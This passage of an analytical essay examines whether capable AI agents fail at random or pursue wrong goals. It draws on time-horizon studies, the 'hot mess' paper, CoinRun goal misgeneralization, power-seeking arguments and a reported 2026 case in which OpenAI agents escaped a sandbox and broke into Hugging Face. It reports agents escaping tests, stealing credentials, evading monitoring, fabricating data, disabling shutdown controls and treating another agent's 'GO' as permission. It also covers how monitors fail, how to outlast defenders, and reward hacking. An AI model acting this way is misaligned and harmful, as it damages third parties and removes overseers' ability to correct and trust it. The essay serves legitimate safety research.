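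Stronger models have come out since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

#### Whether failure is equally likely at every moment

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents may fail at longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, again counted in human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at half of 12-hour tasks, a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks.

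Ord gave up this model in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a newer analysis in which the chance of failure per minute falls as a task continues. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, this is the original half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk is concentrated near the start. The analysis put k at about 0.6 for AI agents, with little change as models improved, and at about 0.37 for people. For a 12-hour horizon, the formula gives these success rates:

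| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People with the same horizon (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The revised model predicts about 80% success at 1.5 hours, which fits METR's figures for public models well. If the risk were constant, the 80% horizon would have been nearly four hours.

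The revision makes agents look worse at short tasks and better at very long ones. An agent with a 6% chance of completing a 120-hour task on each try would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. If its chance per try were 0.1%, that would fall to about 5%.

But the tries may well not be independent. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, most of the failures on unsuitable tasks will come early, so the risk of failure will appear to fall over time even if it is constant within each task. In that case, repeating a task that doesn't suit the agent would achieve little.

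It is also unclear from the data how long a task an agent can complete almost every time. The 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is only a twentieth as long under Ord's preferred formula as under another formula that fits the data slightly better. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and they matter most for a plan in which no mistake can be corrected.

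#### How far to trust the horizons

The upward trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

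Multiplying an AI's time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

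Automatic scoring can also accept illegitimate work. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. A model that retries until a checker accepts its work may produce something that passes the check without completing the task. Models in training can exploit the same weakness in an overseer.

Horizons appear to be much shorter in real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal work with METR horizons estimated from the same models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting benchmark scores into horizons adds error, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Real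 work is messier and often has no automatic score, so we would expect shorter horizons if checks matter as much as the arithmetic suggests.

Even the lower figures come from agents that nobody was trying to stop.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, several OpenAI models, acting as agents without a human directing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models were taking an internal test of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced so that the company could measure their maximum capability. They got out of the isolated test environment and reached the internet before breaking in. OpenAI found that they were trying to get a good result on the test.

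*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reconstructed what happened from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

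Those 17,000 events are closer to a record of many agents trying many things, some of which worked, than to a chain of steps that all had to succeed. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request and identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages through an improvised message board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack. When one agent made a discovery, the others could use it, so any agent's success could help the whole group make progress.

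#### What the agents did after setbacks

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

They also recovered quickly from being cut off. In early July, OpenAI's staff repaired an internal system that the agents had been misusing. The repair erased the message board, although the people in charge didn't know how important it was. By July 8, the agents had built another. After Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and by July 19 they had gained administrator access to a group of its research computers.

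This is strong evidence against the idea that frequent errors will stop an agent from doing anything long and harmful. The agents got quick feedback on most of what they attempted, since a computer either let them in or didn't, and for days a failed attempt had almost no consequences for them.

Yet the same agents were badly wrong about how they would be graded, which they couldn't easily check. Most already had the answers the test asked for, but they believed the grader would also examine how they had found them, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how to satisfy the grader. OpenAI's actual grader didn't check this. The agents did break into the company, but according to OpenAI, their efforts didn't improve their scores. Agents also got in one another's way, and some ignored others' requests to pause.

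#### How favorable the conditions were

OpenAI had switched off or left out much of what normally restrains the agents. In a later test, it found that ChatGPT's setup and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise its surroundings. OpenAI had also given some agents far more computing power for reasoning than its customers can use.

OpenAI already had programs that monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on this test. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't link the attack to its own models until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

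*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the outside investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. It clearly is one for hacking, but it is evidence about only part of the takeover problem, because Hugging Face stopped the agents within days of noticing them and the agents had no plan that required them to survive being stopped.

### When defenders react

The retry formula assumes that a finished step stays finished, but an opponent can often undo it. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had taken. A system trying to get back in would have had to start again, with fewer ways in and with people now looking for it.

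Defenders can also stop an AI after failures it could otherwise have recovered from. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models of roughly this capability use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the 50-step example, raising the share of failures that end the attempt from 10% to 50% cuts the chance of finishing from 29% to 0.3%, even if the system gets no worse at any step. But this protection covers only computers the defenders control, so a copy of a model running elsewhere could fail any number of times while it planned and practiced.

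Defenders also have to be quick. Hugging Face used AI to analyze the attack in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company had to switch to an open model it could run itself.

A plan's duration may matter as much as its number of steps. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each day of discovering and ending an operation. A three-day operation would escape discovery about 86% of the time, but a 100-day operation only about 0.6% of the time. Fast attacks on computers are therefore the hardest to stop this way. A takeover that required months of secret preparation would be much more likely to be discovered, unless the system could hide well enough to make the daily chance of discovery tiny, or reach a point where discovery no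 longer mattered.

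## Whether capable models fail at random or in pursuit of a wrong goal

An AI system that keeps retrying after setbacks, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, is most dangerous if all its attempts serve the same goal. A system that fails at random could still cause a terrible accident, but it wouldn't spend months hiding from its developers or working around their defenses. The classic worry about losing control of AI is that a system will competently pursue a wrong goal, so it matters whether capable models fail that way or at random.

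### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same question many times. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 as the mistakes become entirely random.

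In their coding tasks, automatic tests check each program the model writes, and each test counts as 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. The error is the average squared distance between the row of test results and a row of all ones. The table applies this to three imaginary models.

| The model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same five of ten tests and always fails the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
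| Passes each of the ten tests in half of its runs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Passes each of the ten tests in 99% of its runs | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

For a single test, the share of error due to variance always equals the pass rate. The third model is almost perfect but has by far the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends on what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

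### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. Much stronger models have come out since. The tasks were difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as asking the model whether it wants to survive. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

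On every task, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions make models reason for longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and, except in Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. The researchers suspect that a larger reasoning budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes. Averaging several answers helped more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance are both 0.25, averaging five answers cuts the variance to 0.05 and its share of the error from 50% to 17%. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this,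 because it can't take an action five times and average the results.

The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers sorted general knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

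Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to follow a long sequence of steps toward it.

They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't call such a system safe. They also make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. If the training objective is badly chosen, they worry that the resulting bias will account for most of the errors of very capable models,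 because other sources of error will shrink.

### The survey behind the idea

Three years earlier, one of the study's authors had proposed the "hot mess theory" that greater intelligence usually comes with less coherence (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). Sohl-Dickstein observed that arguments about misaligned superintelligence assume a smarter AI will pursue a single goal more consistently, although humans, the smartest animals, have contradictory aims and often undermine themselves.

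Sohl-Dickstein used a small survey to test how intelligence relates to coherence, meaning roughly how well one consistent set of goals explains a system's behavior. Four acquaintances listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Among AI models, living creatures and organizations, the smarter ones got lower coherence rankings.

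The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that the result could also arise because people find complicated goals harder to recognize. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

Even if the theory is right, a less coherent system may achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly capability multiplied by the fraction of it that a system applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, the system becomes five times as effective. A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a version of the post on a discussion site, made a similar point by restating the argument to imply that stronger agents can't harm weaker ones. But humans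 have driven to extinction many species that the survey's raters would presumably have called more coherent.

### Objections to the study

The fullest critique of the 2026 study is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Its main objection is that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A superhuman system that almost never erred could score close to 1, like the third model in the table, but that score wouldn't be evidence that it was incapable of pursuing a harmful goal. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0.

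An agent that behaves inconsistently between runs might still be consistent within each one, choosing a different bad plan each time and then following it flawlessly. One commenter pointed out that some skilled behavior has to vary, because a player who always bluffed in the same situations would be easy to beat.

In a reply, the researchers accepted part of this criticism. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

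The critique also disputes the emphasis on larger models, arguing that in most of the experiments their errors were at least as consistent as those of smaller models. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. A commenter thought the pattern was too mixed to support either side, and Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship inconsistent in their summary. The critique also objects that the small networks in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they lacked the ability to reach it. Nothing suggests that they were aiming somewhere else, so their bias is a poor stand-in for a wrong goal.

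The link between longer reasoning and more scattered mistakes may partly reflect question difficulty. Models make more mistakes on harder questions, and unless they also pursue wrong goals more often on those questions, the share of scattered mistakes will rise. Comparing attempts at the same question removes much of this problem, but not all. A short argument may lead naturally to only one or two wrong answers, while others seem plausible only after a long argument. Longer attempts would then produce more varied errors because of the question, regardless of the model.

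Error-incoherence also doesn't distinguish between failures that need different remedies. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records. It may have read an instruction not to and lost track of it thousands of words later. It may never have checked whether anyone still needed the records. Or it may have taken everything into account and deleted them anyway. Only the last case suggests that something is wrong with its goals. To tell the cases apart, researchers could repeat the instruction just before the decision, or give the agent an easy way to ask whether the records are needed, and see which failures remain.

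Finally, a model with a harmful goal might behave well whenever it detected signs of a test. Its few visible errors would then be unintentional and as random as any other model's, so the study would classify it as a "hot mess".

Much of the finding about reasoning length still holds as a description of models from 2025. When they reasoned for longer, their wrong answers varied more, even across attempts at the same question. A second try or a vote among several answers will often correct such errors.

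The study is much weaker evidence about goals, mainly because of its tasks. When answering a science question or repairing software, a model gains almost nothing by aiming at something other than the right answer. Hägele and colleagues say they don't believe the objectives behind their tasks were meaningfully misspecified. So the study mostly looked at situations in which a wrong goal was unlikely to show up in the model's behavior.

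### The agent that ran past the coin

As a commenter on the critique argued, the measure does bear on the debate about goals. A system that stays competent in new conditions but has the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it will usually find the action that serves its goal best. The commenter gave a video game agent as an example of this consistent failure. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not competently pursuing a wrong goal.

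Langosco and colleagues trained that agent on CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "run to the right end" required the same behavior, and the reward did not favor either goal.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. To distinguish this from a lack of skill, they counted the runs in which it died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and finished the level. This is capability robustness without goal robustness, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

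How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it was pursuing the coin, because a character crossing a level often runs into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a standard agent reached the coin in 59.1% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The small difference could be due to the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often their agent would have missed an invisible coin. It missed real coins slightly less often, so they had at least some effect on its behavior.

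More varied training largely fixed the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere. As with shortcuts, a few exceptions in the training data were enough to keep the agent from learning the wrong rule. But the researchers knew which exceptions to add because they knew which two goals the original training data didn't distinguish.

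*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that the same thing can happen wherever training is ambiguous between two substantially different goals. A low score alone doesn't prove that it has happened, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also looks for signs of the wrong goal. For instance, in one game a mouse uses keys to open chests. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse that collects a fourth key is probably pursuing keys for their own sake.

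### Wrong goals in language models

Language models learn from far more varied material than a game agent does, and their goals also depend on what people tell them. An agent can therefore lose the intended goal in the middle of a task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulated stock market, where each agent was given a goal to follow while trading. Recent models kept to their goals fairly well, but they often strayed when they had to continue from the records of weaker agents that had already done so. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this effect.

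The wrong goal here came from the records in front of the model, whereas in CoinRun it came from training. The result still shows that a model's adherence to its goal can itself be brittle. It can hold up in direct tests and then fail after a change that a sensible agent would have noticed.

Researchers have also found that further training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful advice or cheating on tasks, can make a language model misbehave on many unrelated subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this "emergent misalignment" alongside goal misgeneralization as another example of unintended generalization from training. The training examples that cause it are bad to begin with, however, whereas CoinRun's reward was correct.

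The closest parallel to CoinRun in a commercial model comes from OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through a dedicated tool. During training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool contacted each other through other channels, and it believes this began as a generalization from the teamwork training. The most severe forms became more common over the course of one training run. The agents had kept the skill of cooperating but not the limits on when to use it. OpenAI based its explanation on records examined afterward, so it is less certain than a result from an experiment that varied the training.

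### The incidents of 2026

In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The models had escaped test environments, set up message boards, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. Most cases had caused no known harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehavior.

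The cases that the public knows about mostly don't look random. In August, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* described one that involved fake identities and attempts to persuade real people to approve malicious code. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes several of the six reports that OpenAI published in September:

- An agent had worked out an answer with computer code but wanted an online source to cite, so it put a file on the public internet without asking the user.
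- A model in training told itself to invent missing data, and an agent left itself a reminder to hide information that didn't match.
- An unreleased research model wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal constraints.

Uploading the file and inventing the data both had the obvious purpose of making the task look finished. The notes are harder to explain as a means to any goal, and may be closer to random failure.

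A strong drive to complete the task, or to get credit for it, also explains much of what happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. If training rewards cheating, a model that cheats has learned what it was taught. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the error comes from a badly specified objective, the exception they made to their own forecast.

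But the agents' goals changed. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and passwords that might be useful to the group. One recognized that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and went ahead. Others read the message board and refused to take part. This looks more like what Menon and colleagues saw in their stock market, where capable models adopted whatever aim the surrounding text supplied, than like a single mind with a single plan.

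#### Why the public cases are a biased sample

Nobody can work out from these disclosures what share of all failures is goal-directed. Suppose a company's agents fail in 100,000 runs. In 99,000 they get confused, crash or hand in poor work, and in 1,000 they cheat or break out of a test environment. Monitors for cheating and break-outs will record only those 1,000 incidents, which all appear purposeful, even though 99% of the failures were not. Journalists then choose the most striking of the 1,000.

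Disclosure is also voluntary, so some serious cases may be missing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites until after outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. If a model ever hid its misbehavior successfully, no one would have a record of it.

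#### Rare but purposeful failures

A failure can occur at random and still be purposeful. Mills reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where it could complete the task only by escaping. If researchers scored each run as they would a coding test, with a pass for not trying to escape, the pass rate would be 98.5%. Variance would then account for 98.5% of the error, and the escape attempts would look almost entirely random. But an escape attempt is directed at a goal. Although whether a particular run goes wrong seems to be a matter of chance, the model can then act quite competently.

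Companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs, according to Mills, so even a 1.5% rate would mean about 1,500 attempts in every 100,000 runs.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and look for the motives behind the worst ones. One way to look for motives would be to repeat an incident under altered conditions. If a model stopped attacking a system once its score no longer depended on the result, it was probably pursuing the score. If it continued, or found another route to the same passwords whenever researchers closed one, it was probably pursuing the access itself. If its behavior changed with the wording of the task and served no consistent goal, the hot mess theory would be the better explanation.

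## What follows for safety arguments that assume convergence

Nobody can yet test the AI systems that people worry about most, so arguments about them often start from a prediction about what all sufficiently capable systems will have in common. Five well-known arguments do this, and all of them get weaker if capable systems can stay brittle. Four are reassuring, and one, about power-seeking, is alarming. In each list of premises below, italics mark the premise that assumes convergence.

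### Overseers that become robust in time

Developers will depend more on overseer models as AI takes on work that people can't judge. The hopeful argument runs:

1. Developers can build overseers from models about as capable as the ones they check.
2. *Models become robust as they become capable, even against inputs selected to fool them.*
3. A robust overseer judges the other model's work correctly.
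4. So overseers will be dependable by the time people need them.

The attacks on Go programs and language models are evidence against the second premise. Even if the premise is true in the long run, it may not become true soon enough. FAR.AI thought robustness might well arrive only after transformative AI, which would be too late for an overseer meant to help train that AI safely.

The third premise can fail even if the second holds, because an overseer that is very hard to trick may still not know the right answer. Suppose an overseer checks a model's verdicts on 1,000 programs, 20 of which contain a subtle kind of bug that the overseer always misses. A model that honestly reports every bug gets 980 verdicts marked as right, while one that predicts what the overseer will think gets all 1,000. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if a model can learn the pattern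 in its overseer's mistakes, then every "robustly capable" model, meaning one that earns the best possible score under any shift, will predict the overseer instead of reporting what it believes. Robustness in the model under training therefore makes the problem worse, since a less robust model might never have learned which bugs the overseer misses.

If the overseer makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, the honest model and the predictor both score perfectly, and training could produce either. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each outcome is. It also applies only to training that depends on a model's behavior, so it might not cover methods that examine a model's internal workings.

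Overseers are still useful where checking is much easier than doing, as with computer-checked proofs. For other work, a developer would have to measure how much searching it takes to find bad output that the overseer approves, and keep the amount of searching done in training below that level.

### Alignment by default

Some people hope that ordinary training will give AI systems human values without any special breakthrough. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) sets out how this might happen:

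1. *A model trained to predict the world learns the same natural concepts that people use.*
2. Human values are part of one such concept, the concept of a human, so the model will contain a simple representation of them.
3. Developers then train the model on data about what people want, and the easiest way for it to do well is to use the representation it already has.
4. So the finished system pursues human values.

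Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that models would end up with a simple representation of human values, a 10–20% chance that the rest would then work, and about 10% for the whole path. His main worry was that data about what people want always measure something slightly different, such as which answers people approve of. The data must be good enough to single out human values but too noisy for the system to work out how people produced the data. If the system can work that out, it can score better by modeling the people who give the ratings. Wentworth warned that this window "may not even exist". Greater capability could narrow it, because a more capable system would find the raters easier to model.

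A system can have a concept of human values without pursuing them, so the evidence for shared representations supports only the first step of the safety argument, and mostly for ordinary inputs.

More recent optimists point to how models behave. *Alignment will happen by default*, a post from November 2025, observes that models have remained nice and somewhat naive even as companies have trained them harder with rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about an AI system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said it would not, for sensible moral reasons.

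Such answers are good evidence that language models understand what people mean, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do during a difficult task. The Hugging Face agent that paused because it lacked permission also understood the rule, but it went ahead because of what another agent told it.

#### Agreement under hard optimization

Agreement on ordinary cases may not last when a system searches hard for the best possible outcome. Suppose a system's idea of a good plan matches people's idea except for one plan in a million, which people would find horrifying but the system rates above all others. A test on 10,000 random plans would have a 99% chance of showing perfect agreement. The chance that the system ends up choosing a horrifying plan depends on how many plans it considers:

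| How the system chooses | Chance of a horrifying plan |
|---|---|
| Takes one plan at random | 0.0001% |
| Takes the best-rated of 1,000 plans | 0.1% |
| Takes the best-rated of a million plans | 63% |
| Takes the best-rated of ten million plans | 99.995% |

The example assumes the worst kind of error, in which the system badly overrates some plans. A search for the highest rating will find those plans, however rare they are. If the system instead underrated a few good plans, a wider search would do little harm.

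Developers could limit the search, for example by having the system pick at random from the best-rated 1% of ordinary plans. The chance of picking a horrifying plan would then be at most 0.01%, though the system would also miss some excellent ones. Shared concepts are thus a fairly good reason to trust a system that does familiar things in familiar ways, but a poor reason to trust one that searches for extreme solutions nobody has considered.

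### Power-seeking and coherent preferences

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. This idea, called instrumental convergence, underlies many arguments that AI could take over:

1. *Sufficiently capable agents have coherent preferences, and act as if they were maximizing expected utility.* That is, they choose the action with the best average result, after weighting the value of each outcome by its probability.
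2. Resources, continued operation and open options make almost any goal easier to achieve.
3. So capable agents with almost any goal will seek power.
4. A sufficiently capable agent that sought power at people's expense would disempower humanity.

#### Whether capable agents must be coherent

People usually defend the first premise by pointing out that incoherent agents lose out. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent each time it swaps a drink for one it prefers. Anyone can offer it three swaps that leave it with its original drink and three cents poorer, and can repeat this as often as they like. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a classic introduction to this kind of reasoning.

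*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) objects that no theorem proves the claim the argument depends on. The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's choices fit expected utility maximization if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. It doesn't show that an agent that violates these conditions will lose anything.

One of the conditions is completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not change this, although it would make someone who was exactly indifferent prefer the egg. A trader might try to exploit this person by offering the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, and then the egg alone in exchange for the album. The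 person can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent could therefore avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility.

An agent can also be highly capable and still be exploitable. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* allows that a machine might sometimes go in circles because avoiding this would take too much computation, but supposes that humans couldn't notice. Although KataGo's mistakes were of a different kind, amateurs could see and exploit them once a program had found them.

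Experiments on language models have given conflicting results. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and concluded that larger models had more coherent preferences. *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test. It took 100 of these outcomes, added three worse and three better versions of each, and had models compare all seven versions with 30 other statements. A model passed against a given statement only if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose that outcome.

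Across 16 model setups, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best was 80.1%. The models knew which versions were better, because they picked the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. Coherence did not rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but letting the models reason first helped all three:

| GPT-5.4 model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
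|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, but a model that ignores the improvements altogether still passes. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, responded unusually little to them. A dip may also mean that the model couldn't rank two options and picked one arbitrarily. The study is therefore decent evidence that these models don't have one clean ranking of outcomes, but weaker evidence that they can't pursue a goal consistently within a single task.

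#### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad mainly objects to the third premise. An agent may not pursue power even when power would be useful to it, and it may pursue some power without wanting to control the world. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would lack such scruples or override them.

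In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which is one final state, or enter a room with three other final states. If every way of ranking the four states is equally likely, the agent's favorite is in the room three times out of four, so the agent does better by staying switched on under most possible goals.

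Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland", a large region that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states, the same reasoning implies that 96% of possible goals favor going there. The result depends on how the world is divided into states and on treating every ranking of those states as equally likely. Training doesn't produce goals at random, so counting possible goals can't replace evidence about which ones it produces.

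Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. For agents that maximize expected utility, Tarsney proves that having more options is a convergent goal in several precise senses. But some forms of power can't be compared without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes:

- In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely.
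- In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, and the other nine share the rest equally.

An agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the first position, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 92%. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting it instead of 11%.

An agent with near-absolute power could bring about almost any outcome, so it would do well whatever it wanted. Tarsney thinks such power would tempt most expected utility maximizers, unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by seeking it. The convergence argument is therefore strongest for a system with a real chance of gaining such power, and much weaker for one with many powerful rivals. Brittleness lowers a system's chance of gaining that power, but it would discourage only a system that knew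 it was brittle.

#### Whether occasional power-seeking is enough

Current agents sometimes take power they aren't supposed to have. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent could take computing credits from another team without approval, or disable the controls that were about to shut down its work. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, taking the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models.

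Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. In two of the eight versions of each task, the instructions allowed the shortcut, so taking it did not always break a rule. The pattern looks more like determination to finish a job than a general desire for power.

Such behavior falls well short of what a takeover would need. An agent that grabs resources only when it is stuck has no obvious reason to keep them afterward, or to spend months hiding a plan. It could still do serious damage. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 runs. Separate episodes can also add up if agents share what they gain, as agents did when they collected passwords at Hugging Face.

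Developers can penalize a model for seeking power when they see it. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that seeking power often leads to results that developers reward, so penalties may teach the model to do it discreetly. An incoherent model is less likely to carry out a long plan against people, but its good behavior in tests is also weaker evidence of how it will behave in other situations. Ajayi and colleagues point out that people can trust an agent only if its behavior in one situation helps to predict its behavior in another.

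### Models that fail simple tests

Strange blunders make it tempting to dismiss the danger from a model altogether:

1. *Abilities rise together, so any system able to cause a catastrophe could also do simple things.*
2. This model fails at simple things.
3. So it can't cause a catastrophe.

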